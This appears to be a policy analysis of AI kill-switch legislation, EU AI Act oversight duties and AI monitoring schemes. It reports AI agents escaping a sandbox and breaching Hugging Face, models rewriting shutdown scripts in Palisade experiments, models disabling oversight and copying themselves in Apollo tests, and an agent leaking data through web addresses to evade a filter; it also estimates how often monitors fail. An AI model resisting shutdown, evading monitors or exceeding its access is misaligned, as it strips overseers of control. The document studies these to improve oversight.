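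The Secretary can issue an emergency order only after determining that a covered incident "has occurred". Some supporters describe a wider power. Brad Carson, of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in the press release *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill would let the government act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The draft mentions credible risk only in a passage about the graduated measures companies might have to be able to take. If an evaluation showed that a model was likely to sabotage its own shutdown, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order until the model did so outside a test.

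### The exclusion of structured testing

The draft bill probably covers neither the Hugging Face breach nor the Fable 5 order, although its sponsors cite both and claim that the bill addresses the problems behind them.

An occurrence is a covered incident only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The draft defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment that simulates real conditions and uses adversarial methods to find a system's flaws. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test of their hacking ability when they attacked Hugging Face. In *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, Lieu (2026) himself describes the episode as a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox.

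One can also read the exclusion more narrowly, with a more sensible result. A sandbox that agents have escaped is no longer a controlled environment, and Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of any test, so the attack arguably took place outside the testing even though the test caused it. But "controlled environment" appears in the definition of red-teaming, and the draft leaves "other structured testing" undefined. The agents were also working on their test problems throughout. The draft therefore covers the breach if "outside" refers to where something happens, but not if it refers to what the system was doing at the time. A company facing a fine of $20 million a day would argue for the second reading.

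The sponsors probably did not intend this. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Any such law needs some exclusion for laboratory tests, but SB 53's is narrower and exempts deception only in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The draft might still have applied to the events that led up to the breach. OpenAI's agents first built their message board and reached the internet during training in May, and training may not count as testing. In that case, OpenAI might have owed the government a report in June.

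The Secretary could not close the gap alone, because the draft lets the Secretary revise the definitions of covered companies and covered systems every year, but not the definition of a covered incident. Congress could close it with one sentence, for example by ending the exclusion as soon as a system affects a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test.

The Fable 5 case fits the draft no better. Amazon's researchers were probing the model's safeguards, which looks like red-teaming. Fable 5 did not kill anyone, hide anything from a monitor or ignore an instruction to shut down. The government would have struggled to justify its June order under the draft, and would presumably still have used export controls, which the draft leaves in place. In their press release, the sponsors call that use of export law awkward.

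A smaller weakness is that the definition of a covered company excludes a laboratory that trains a very capable model but sells nothing, no matter what its agents do internally. A company like OpenAI is covered because of its existing products, and its duties then seem to extend to its unreleased models.

### Twenty million dollars a day

In late September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. OpenAI has not confirmed the figure. If it is right, the company takes in about $192 million a day, and the largest fine in the draft is a little over 10% of a day's revenue.

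An emergency order would more likely affect one model than the whole business. Suppose the model brings in a third of OpenAI's revenue, or $64 million a day, and half of that covers the cost of running it. By defying the order, the company would keep $32 million a day and pay $20 million in fines. In the deterrence formula, *p* is close to 1 here because the government would see at once that customers were still using the model, so deterrence is weak because *F*, the fine, is too small. The same fine is severe for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold of $500 million a year. That is about $1.4 million a day, so the fine would be more than 14 times its daily revenue.

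Besides imposing a fine, the Secretary can refer a case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for an injunction. A judge can punish defiance of the injunction with escalating fines and even imprisonment. Customers and investors would also react. A large company would probably obey, as Anthropic did in June. But Anthropic faced a stronger threat, since a wilful breach of export controls is a crime that can carry up to 20 years in prison. The draft provides only civil penalties, and the Secretary must offer a hearing before imposing them.

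### When a system has a reason to leave its off switch alone

The law depends on the company being willing to stop its AI system, and also on the system stopping when the company tells it to. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, describes one set of conditions under which a system would do so.

In the game, a robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, in which case a person can let it proceed or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is good for the person but is unsure what that is. Suppose it believes that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, the expected value is

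0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, a well-informed person will allow the action when it is good and veto it when it is bad, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. It does not need a rule about obeying people, because the veto gives it information it lacks.

This advantage depends on the robot's uncertainty:

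| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the person | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain about what the person wants gains nothing from letting them veto its action, because it expects them to agree. It then has no reason to disable or protect the switch, and even a slight disadvantage to waiting would give it a reason to disable it.

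People also make mistakes. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether by vetoing a good action or allowing a bad one, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* in the original example. The robot should therefore wait only if *e* is below 0.4, the probability that its proposed action is bad. For any probability above one half in the table, the robot defers only while the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A robot that is 99% sure its action is good would ignore anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. By this logic, a government that shuts models down on weak evidence gives even a well-meaning system less reason to defer to it.

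The game also assumes that the robot cares about the person's good. Suppose instead that an agent simply gains 10 from finishing its task, and that its operator would stop it with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth 10 and waiting is worth 6. With the same numbers, the first robot had a reason to wait, but this agent has a reason to get round the switch. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) gives related examples in which a programmer's error about the robot's possible goals leads it to ignore an instruction to shut down. A legislature cannot make a system uncertain in the right way and can only require developers to try. Developers also do not build today's language models to calculate human welfare explicitly.

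### The shutdown experiments

Palisade Research tested what language models do when a shutdown interrupts their work. Each model controlled a computer and worked through a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, it received a notice that the computer would shut down when the model requested the next problem. The model could find and change the script that carried out the shutdown. Some models rewrote the script so that it did nothing, and then finished the problems.

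OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when nobody had told it to permit the shutdown. When Palisade added an instruction to allow it, the figure fell to about 7 in 100. Models from Anthropic and Google rarely or never interfered in those early runs. Palisade then extended the work to 13 models and more than 100,000 trials. Interference rates varied widely between models and with the wording, and in the worst case a model interfered in 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers normally put their most authoritative rules.

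Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, argued in July 2025 that the early results reflected ambiguous instructions. The models had been told to complete the problems and also to allow a shutdown, but not which mattered more. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the models' reasoning and found that the models treated the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. When they added an instruction that allowing the shutdown took priority, even if the problems remained unfinished, the models they tested stopped interfering.

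This explanation is convincing for o3 and gives good reason to doubt that it wanted to survive. It explains less of Palisade's later results, in which some models continued to interfere with shutdown after the researchers had made the instruction clearer. Even when ambiguity is the cause, regulators still have reason to worry, because people who set tasks for AI agents will often forget to mention shutdown. An employee with a report due at five o'clock would not obstruct a fire evacuation to finish it, even if nobody had told him which instruction takes priority. However, a developer can fix a known ambiguity in a prompt, so this cause is much easier to correct than a settled preference for staying on.

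The setting was artificial. The problems were trivial, nothing depended on the shutdown, and a model might have treated the editable script as part of the puzzle. Palisade also put a language model in control of a robot dog with a physical shutdown button, and in some trials the model changed the code so that the button would not work. The machine was real in this test, but the model may still not have treated the shutdown as serious. In support of the Kill Switch Act, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cites another kind of test, in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Apollo Research published such results in December 2024, but it had given the models a strong goal and planted documents about their replacement, and the files they copied were dummies.

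Real attempts to stop misbehaving agents have gone better. During a hacking evaluation in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers, ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*. OpenAI was also able to switch off its agents that month once it knew what they had done. These are only two cases, and in both the agents ran on computers that their operators controlled.

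### Finding the right switch

A company can turn off the computers a model runs on without the model's cooperation. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner article by Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. Bambauer and Nguyen present the scene as science fiction that makes for bad policy. Even in that scene, someone could cut the power at the data centre, if they knew which data centre it was and could accept losing everything else that ran there.

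*AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and three colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the practical difficulty of a shutdown. It lists several levels at which someone can intervene, from chips and power supplies to software and network connections. Each level has its own owner, who may not be the developer. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network provider can block one address or many, but broader measures cause more disruption.

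Blocking an account or an address may be enough to stop a person misusing a public model. If an agent has escaped without its operator's knowledge, the authorities may need several broad measures and may have to coordinate the parties that control them. They have to find out where the incident originates, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who can carry out that measure, and how to confirm that it worked. The Kill Switch Act gives the Secretary power over only one of these parties, the company that runs the AI system. An order to the developer will not stop agents that have moved to someone else's computers, and it cannot recall copies of a model that other people hold.

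Stop orders need confirmation because they can appear to succeed when they have not. Eurasia Review's article describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator withdraws its authority to redirect shipments. The main interface acknowledges the order, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated work, keeps issuing changes through another service. This can happen without any system intending to disobey. The draft Act requires the company to confirm that it has carried out an emergency order, and the government must then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. This is one of the Act's better provisions, although the check would come only after the order and could be slow.

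Companies already sell tools for shutting down AI agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company. An operator can use it to stop a single request, an agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. That is plausible for credentials the company issued. But OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face partly with login credentials that other people had left exposed, and no operator could have revoked those through its own system.

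A more ambitious proposal would build the switch into hardware. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Each chip would stop when its licence expired unless someone renewed it, so the authorities could stop a runaway system without finding it, though they would still have to know which licences to withhold. Chips already in use lack this feature, and whoever issued the licences would hold great power over the companies that needed them.

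### Objections to giving the government a switch

Congress has not passed the Kill Switch Act, which had stalled by September according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026). ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* reports that an attempt to fast-track a similar Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, failed on 16 September, and that Tom Kean Jr, a Republican congressman, introduced a House bill of the same name eight days later. The Senate normally fast-tracks a bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can refuse, so the failure does not show that a majority opposed it. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom set up an expert panel on 18 September to study a kill switch among other measures. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required one.

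Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, is among the opponents of a federal switch. In 2020 he and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced a bill to limit the president's emergency power to shut down communications networks, arguing that such powers invite abuse. An official with the power to turn off an AI system could use it to punish a company that had displeased the administration, or to shut down a service that many people use to find information. The June order makes this worry more concrete, because the government took a product used by hundreds of millions of people off the market without giving detailed reasons, and its maker still believes the grounds were weak.

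But that happened under existing law, so rejecting the Act would not remove the power. The Act would add conditions by requiring the Secretary to identify a covered incident, consult two other officials and report to Congress, and by letting the company go to a federal appeals court. These conditions are weaker than they look. The company can ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The draft also sets no expiry date for an order. An emergency order that a federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. A similar limit in the Act would answer much of this objection without slowing a shutdown.

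*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026), published in Lawfare, objects that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The Act names an official who may give the order, but it is less clear about what the order may turn off. A shutdown could cover one product, the model behind it or every model that shares its weights, and the Fable 5 order had to name two products because they were the same underlying model. The Act is weakest on when a shutdown is justified, because its definition of a covered incident includes a chatbot carrying out an unwanted errand but probably omits the Hugging Face breach. Lawmakers can fix these problems with more careful drafting, so the objection is a better argument for amending the bill than for dropping it.

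Others say that a mandatory switch would be dangerous. An opinion article in CyberScoop compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip promoted by the American government in the 1990s that gave officials a way to decode messages. Critics warned that others could exploit the same opening, and the government abandoned the chip. An attacker who seized an AI company's shutdown controls could likewise disable services across the economy. The comparison is imperfect, because the Act's draft gives officials no technical access to any model. They would send an order and the company would carry it out. Most laboratories also already have ways to shut down their systems, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC, according to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026). He thinks that lawmakers may need to make them mandatory. The controls need protection from intruders and from the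 AI systems themselves, but the draft does not specify any.

That omission supports a complaint by Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says a federal standard could create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies would meet and never exceed. A company could satisfy the draft's wording with a button that works on a cooperative model but has never been tried on an uncooperative one. A better standard would require the company to show that the switch works on agents it has told to evade shutdown, much as OpenAI tested its monitors against a model that was trying to get past them.

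Gary Barlet of Illumio, a security company, tells ITPro that a shutdown could disrupt workflows overnight at businesses that depend on the models and cause economic harm if the government used the power too aggressively or without clear standards. Smaller firms are more exposed because they often rely on a single model. In June, companies that had built Fable 5 into their software lost access without notice, including American companies that the export order was not meant to affect.

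The draft partly addresses this. When writing the rules, the Secretary must consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to use milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving its users to a backup or an earlier version. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could switch to those. Darren Guccione, who runs the security company Keeper, accepts that a kill switch would not make AI secure but thinks it would set a minimum for emergencies. Customers can also prepare for a shutdown, as they do for power cuts, by keeping a second supplier.

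This kind of preparation matters for human control of AI as well as for business. The more hospitals, banks and power companies rely on one model, the more harm an official would do by ordering it off, and the longer that official would probably hesitate. That hesitation could make a kill switch useless in practice even if the AI system never interfered with it.

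## The European Union's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them, and it lists what those people must be able to do. Officials who hesitate to switch off a whole model may hope that someone working with it will catch a bad decision before a shutdown is needed.

### What Article 14 requires

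The duty falls mainly on the provider, the Act's term for a company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market. A company can be a provider without having trained the underlying model, for example if it builds a hiring tool around another company's language model.

The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, first requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The aim, set out in the second paragraph, is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when someone uses the system as intended or misuses it in a reasonably foreseeable way. An agent that evades an instruction during its intended work can create such a risk even if nobody has misused it.

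Under the third paragraph, oversight must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it is used. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider of credit-scoring software might include a control that halts the software and instruct the deployer to have a loan officer check every refusal.

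The fourth paragraph lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each item assumes something about the system or about people:

| The overseer must be able to | What this assumes |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and detect anomalies | The records show what the system really did |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output | People who know of the tendency can resist it |
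| Interpret the output correctly | The available explanations are accurate |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The person sees the output in time, or can undo its effects |
| Intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state with a "stop" button or similar procedure | The system stops when told to, and has a safe state to stop in |

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on an identification until two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law may exempt police and border authorities on the ground that the rule is disproportionate.

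*Regulating AI Agents* calls the assumptions behind the fourth paragraph naive when the system is an AI agent. Agents can act faster than anyone can follow, and one that has already sent money or deleted data may have no safe state to return to. But the paragraph still provides a clear legal answer when a system resists control. If a system disables its own stop button, the provider has probably failed to design it as the Act requires, regardless of what the system intended.

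The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that none of this clearly obliges a deployer to carry out the oversight measures the provider has specified. The text seems a little stronger than that, because it leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which presupposes that they implement them. Still, a court would have to infer the duty, and neither article specifies how many overseers a deployer needs or how long a review should take.

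### Which systems the duty covers, and when

High-risk systems fall into two groups. The first covers listed uses, which include recruitment, credit assessment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The second covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

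Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its intended use. Article 14 would cover an agent sold for ranking job applicants, but normally not the same agent sold for writing software. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which is not a listed use, so Article 14 would not have covered them even if it had applied at the time.

The duty of human oversight is one of the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, and it does not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* recounts, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legislators said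 they delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their national authorities.

Systems already on the market before the relevant date get a further concession. According to Legal 500, the Act applies to them only if their design changes significantly after that date, with a separate rule for systems that public authorities use. A company that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore keep it outside Article 14 as long as its design stays much the same. Providers often replace an agent's underlying model, so regulators will have to decide whether a new model counts as a significant design change. If it does not, the concession could cover a large part of the market for years.

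### Duties for general-purpose models

The Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. These duties have applied since August 2025. The strictest cover models with systemic risk, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on them. Developers must test these models, including by simulating attacks, and must assess and mitigate systemic risks from the "development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the models (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*).

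A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these binding duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, but Meta has refused. The Code lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers have to consider, and it treats a model's ability to evade human oversight as one source of that risk. *Regulating AI Agents* finds that the Code offers almost no guidance on how to address it. The Code does not discuss model-level emergency stops or procedures for overseeing agents, and mostly leaves developers to choose the measures they consider appropriate. It briefly mentions making a model's reasoning transparent, but OpenAI's own tests indicate that Astra's written reasoning reveals less than Sol's did.

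The Code is more specific about the developer's staff. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes a commitment to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. The people who hold these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. This makes sense for a company in which one team sees a warning and another decides whether to carry on. But OpenAI misread the warnings before the Hugging Face breach even though it had signed the Code.

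Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, get access to a model for testing, require measures to reduce risk, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Unconfirmed reports put OpenAI's revenue near $70 billion a year. At that level, the maximum fine would be about $2.1 billion, or 2,100 times the largest penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

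The European Commission's *Article 93* also allows the Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". Its AI Office, which supervises these developers, may begin with a structured dialogue, and the Commission can bind the developer to any commitments it offers. Article 93 has no emergency timetable, so the power resembles a product recall more than an immediate shutdown.

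### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, asking how many incidents their agents had caused and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that companies report incidents, but that the Commission lacks an overall picture and has learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing.

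The Commission may open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The companies would have a serious defence. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the exemption ends when a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market.

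The exclusion for structured testing in the United States' draft AI Kill Switch Act has the same problem. The Commission's reading is sensible, and the duty to mitigate risks from a model's "development" partly supports it. But the research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, and a court may hold that a developer owes these duties only for models it markets. The Commission's case is stronger for Sol's small share of the attack, if Sol was already on sale in Europe.

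### What people can and cannot oversee

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. To reduce harm in this way, an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to step in and have enough control to do so. Legislatures have often assumed that overseers have both.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal and technology scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, some stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and some required "meaningful" human involvement. Green found that the evidence did not support the assumption that people could provide the oversight these policies required. He also argued that the policies made it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because human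 review gave false reassurance. He proposed requiring agencies to show that the planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. Article 14 requires effective oversight, but it doesn't expressly require the provider to test this with real overseers.

Much of the evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine. It can cause errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its advice against other evidence. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task. Some had only ordinary instruments, and the others also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, the students who had it responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with 97%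 for those without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although their instruments contradicted it.

Professionals make the same errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of the suggestions wrong. This is how often the radiologists chose the right grade:

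| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, which supports the Act's demand for competent overseers, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The sample of 27 was small, and nearly a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, far more than would be the case with a useful product. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, because a radiologist who has seen the system succeed a thousand times has less reason to doubt it.

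Article 14 addresses automation bias by requiring that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. Skitka and her colleagues tested something similar in a later flight study, published in 2000. Training people about automation bias reduced errors of commission, in which they follow bad advice, but not errors of omission, in which they miss what the machine failed to report. An overseer of a system that conceals its actions needs to avoid errors of omission. The same study found that two-person crews made about as many errors as people working alone. The crews worked together, whereas the Act's two-person rule for biometric identification requires separate checks, so the finding does not refute the rule, but it is a good reason to enforce the separation.

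Human review can still improve results. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both where people were better than the AI system at the task, and to do worse than the AI system alone where they were not. Human checks on accuracy will therefore probably become less useful as systems improve, but people may still have to decide whether an accurate system is doing something unlawful or cruel. The systems in the flight and mammography experiments did not try to deceive their overseers, so those experiments probably understate how hard it is to supervise a system that resists.

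### Responsibility without control

Badly designed oversight can also harm the overseer. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its maker, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

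In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept misclassifying her. Uber disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever its own software was driving and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal crash investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that comes from watching a machine that usually works.

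Vasquez could have braked, so she had more control than many overseers of AI agents will have. The AI Act puts its oversight duties on companies, and a deployer that gave its overseers neither authority nor support would break the law. But the Act does not stop an employer from blaming the employee. Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people who formally make the final decision will rubber-stamp the AI system's suggestions. A log would then show that a named person had approved the harmful action, and a company could use that record to present the action as that person's mistake.

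### Permission requests and 30,000 agents

Many agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. The figure doesn't show whether users had stopped reading the requests or most of them were harmless.

An earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), counted how often people skipped the requests. New users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. That can be a reasonable form of oversight, and Article 14 would allow it,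 but it works only if somebody is watching and the agent is slow enough to follow.

The following example is illustrative. It takes 30,000 agents, Anthropic's figure for one of its internal platforms, and assumes that each takes one consequential action a minute and that a person needs 30 seconds to review it. The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is

*agents × actions per minute × minutes per review = 30,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 15,000*

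The agents work 168 hours a week, while a full-time employee works about 40. The company would therefore need 4.2 employees for each post, or 63,000 in all, before allowing for holidays and illness. They would review 43.2 million actions a day. Each reviewer would make 120 decisions an hour, nearly all of them approvals, and these conditions are ideal for automation bias. The assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a tenth of the estimate would mean 1,500 reviewers working at a time, which is still a lot for one platform.

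### AI systems that supervise other AI systems

The usual answer is to let AI systems do most of the reviewing. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let weaker overseers, human or artificial, supervise stronger systems. Article 14 requires oversight by natural persons, but it also mentions suitable "human-machine interface tools", so an AI monitor could assist a human overseer without replacing one.

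In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Joshua Engels and three co-authors treat supervision as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system that is trying to get past it. They use Elo ratings, the method by which chess federations rank players. If the stronger side leads by *d* points in the contest itself, the weaker side wins with probability

*1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))*

A lead of 400 points leaves the overseer with a 9.1% chance. But a lead in general ability need not produce the same lead in a particular contest, since finding a flaw may be easier than hiding one. Engels and his co-authors therefore had models of different ability play four oversight games and measured how skill in each game rose with general ability. For a system 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated these rates of successful oversight:

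| Game | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about detecting hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor planted in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

These estimates are for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check in the chain has to succeed. Suppose that the final system is 800 points ahead of the first overseer, and that the rules of the contest give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points at each step:

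| Steps in the chain | Chance that each check succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

In this hypothetical case, four steps work best, and the chain still fails two times in three. Engels and his co-authors took their measurements from games played by models that are now old, so their figures don't predict how often a real monitor will fail. Their more useful finding is that success varies greatly with the task, so a regulator should not accept a monitor's record in debates as evidence that it can find backdoors.

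Later tests used agents doing more realistic work. Neil Kale and colleagues, in *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (2025), found that a well-organised monitor could supervise an agent built on a stronger model. Detection became harder when the agent knew about the monitor. People helped most when they saw only the cases the monitor had flagged. This raised the detection rate by about 15%, with false alarms held at 1%.

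In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a monitor of this kind in a mode of Claude Code, where a classifier, itself an AI model, decides which actions may go ahead without a person's approval. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The 52 cases are a small sample, but if the same rates held for the 30,000 agents, the monitor would raise 120 false alarms a minute, which 60 reviewers could handle instead of 15,000. If one action in 100,000 were harmful, the monitor would miss about 73 of the 432 harmful actions each day.

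Whether 73 failures a day are tolerable depends on what the agents can do. The monitor may also miss more if it runs on the same model as the agents and shares their blind spots. Evaluation awareness may also make agents easier to catch in a test than in use. The human overseer now has to judge whether the monitor works, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. An overseer can do this by studying samples and trends over days or weeks, but that is too slow to stop a particular action.

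### Giving overseers less to review

A company could have people review only the actions that nobody can undo. On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers recommended stronger testing, oversight and safeguards where a deployment is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse, as DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) reports. Anthropic's February study estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public interface appeared irreversible. At that rate, the 30,000 agents would produce 240 such actions a minute. The company would need 120 reviewers if each review took 30 seconds, or 1,200 if it took five minutes, which seems more suitable for an action that nobody can reverse.

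This approach has a weakness, because somebody has to classify the actions beforehand. Reading an exposed password changes nothing, yet OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials to enter Hugging Face, so a good list would require review when an agent first gains access to something new. It would also treat disclosure as irreversible, since nobody can make the recipient of private data forget it, even though copying the data deletes nothing. The agent should not classify its own actions, because an agent trying to avoid review could label them all reversible.

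Limits on permissions further reduce the need for judgement. In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) gives the example of an agent that can send email, search a database and browse the web. A filter checks its emails for confidential data, so the agent sends the data out through the browser in a web address. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, would make every external action pass through a single gate that checks whether the agent has permission for it. His argument rests on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour will break a given rule. A computer can, however, always check a single request against a list of permissions.

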